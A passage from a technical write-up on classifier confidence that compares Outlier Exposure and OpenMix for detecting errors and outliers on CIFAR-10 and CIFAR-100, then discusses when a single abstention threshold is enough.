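| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 30.2% | 38.8% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 38.6% | 45.9% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 65.7% | 71.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 56.6% | 63.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 62.8% | 70.4% | 62.2% |

Outlier Exposure let more errors through in all six cases, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. The AUC for separating correct answers from errors also fell, though only negligibly for CIFAR-10 with the first two networks.

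Zhu and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure lowered the network's confidence in its correct answers, bringing it closer to the network's confidence in its errors. The method also packed images of the same class more tightly in the network's feature space. This helps separate outliers from known images, but it discards information about which known images are hard to classify.

Some of this drawback would remain even if training worked perfectly. The mixture can give higher confidence to a blurry photograph of a familiar-looking truck than to a clear photograph of an unfamiliar-looking one, even though the classifier is more likely to be right about the clear one if both show known classes. The trained confidence is the best guide to errors among known inputs, and any number that also reflects novelty has to differ from it.

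Zhu and colleagues' method, OpenMix, adds a "none of these" class and trains on blends of images from the known classes and surrogate outliers. A blend that is 70% truck gets a label of 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "none of these". At test time, the confidence is the largest probability among the known classes.

An experiment with the CIFAR-10 ResNet isolates the effect of the label. Training on the same kind of blend, but with the outlier's share of the label spread evenly over the known classes, left 61.8% of errors undetected, compared with 39.6% for OpenMix. Using the extra class without blending left 40.0% undetected. The choice between a uniform target and an extra class made a large difference here, although the two performed about equally well in the detection tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

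The tradeoff is that OpenMix rejects fewer real outliers than Outlier Exposure does. Over six sets of outliers for CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet accepted 40.8% of outliers after ordinary training, 16.9% with OpenMix and 3.5% with Outlier Exposure. OpenMix is therefore the better choice for a team that expects mostly blurry images of known classes, such as trucks, and Outlier Exposure is better if most of the images will show other things.

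### When one number is enough

Many systems offer only one control, a threshold below which they refuse to answer. If accepting an outlier is as bad as any other error and every refusal leads to the same action, such a system needs only one number, the chance that its answer is correct. That chance is p(in|x) × c, so the expected loss from accepting is 1 − p(in|x) × c. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes a similar approach. It compares how well an input fits the inputs that the classifier gets right with how well it fits those it gets wrong, whether or not the wrong ones are outliers.

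When there are many classes, the mixture's confidence is a good substitute for this number because it exceeds it only very slightly. With ten classes and a referral cost of 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 on the mixture's confidence accepts some inputs that should be referred, but each such mistake adds less than 0.06 to the expected cost.

With two classes, the mixture's confidence can't fall below 0.5, so a system with the same threshold never refers anything. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would catch Y but also refer X. A two-class system with a single threshold should therefore use p(in|x) × c, or the largest known-class probability from a K+1-class classifier.

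Using plain confidence as a single score is also safer when p(in|x) is misleading, as the outlier score was for textures in the plug-in experiments. A second number helps only if it adds information, and on near outliers Li, Sha and colleagues measured gains of a fraction of a point.

Storing both estimates is still worthwhile even if the system shows only their product, because correcting for a change in the outlier rate requires p(in|x) separately.
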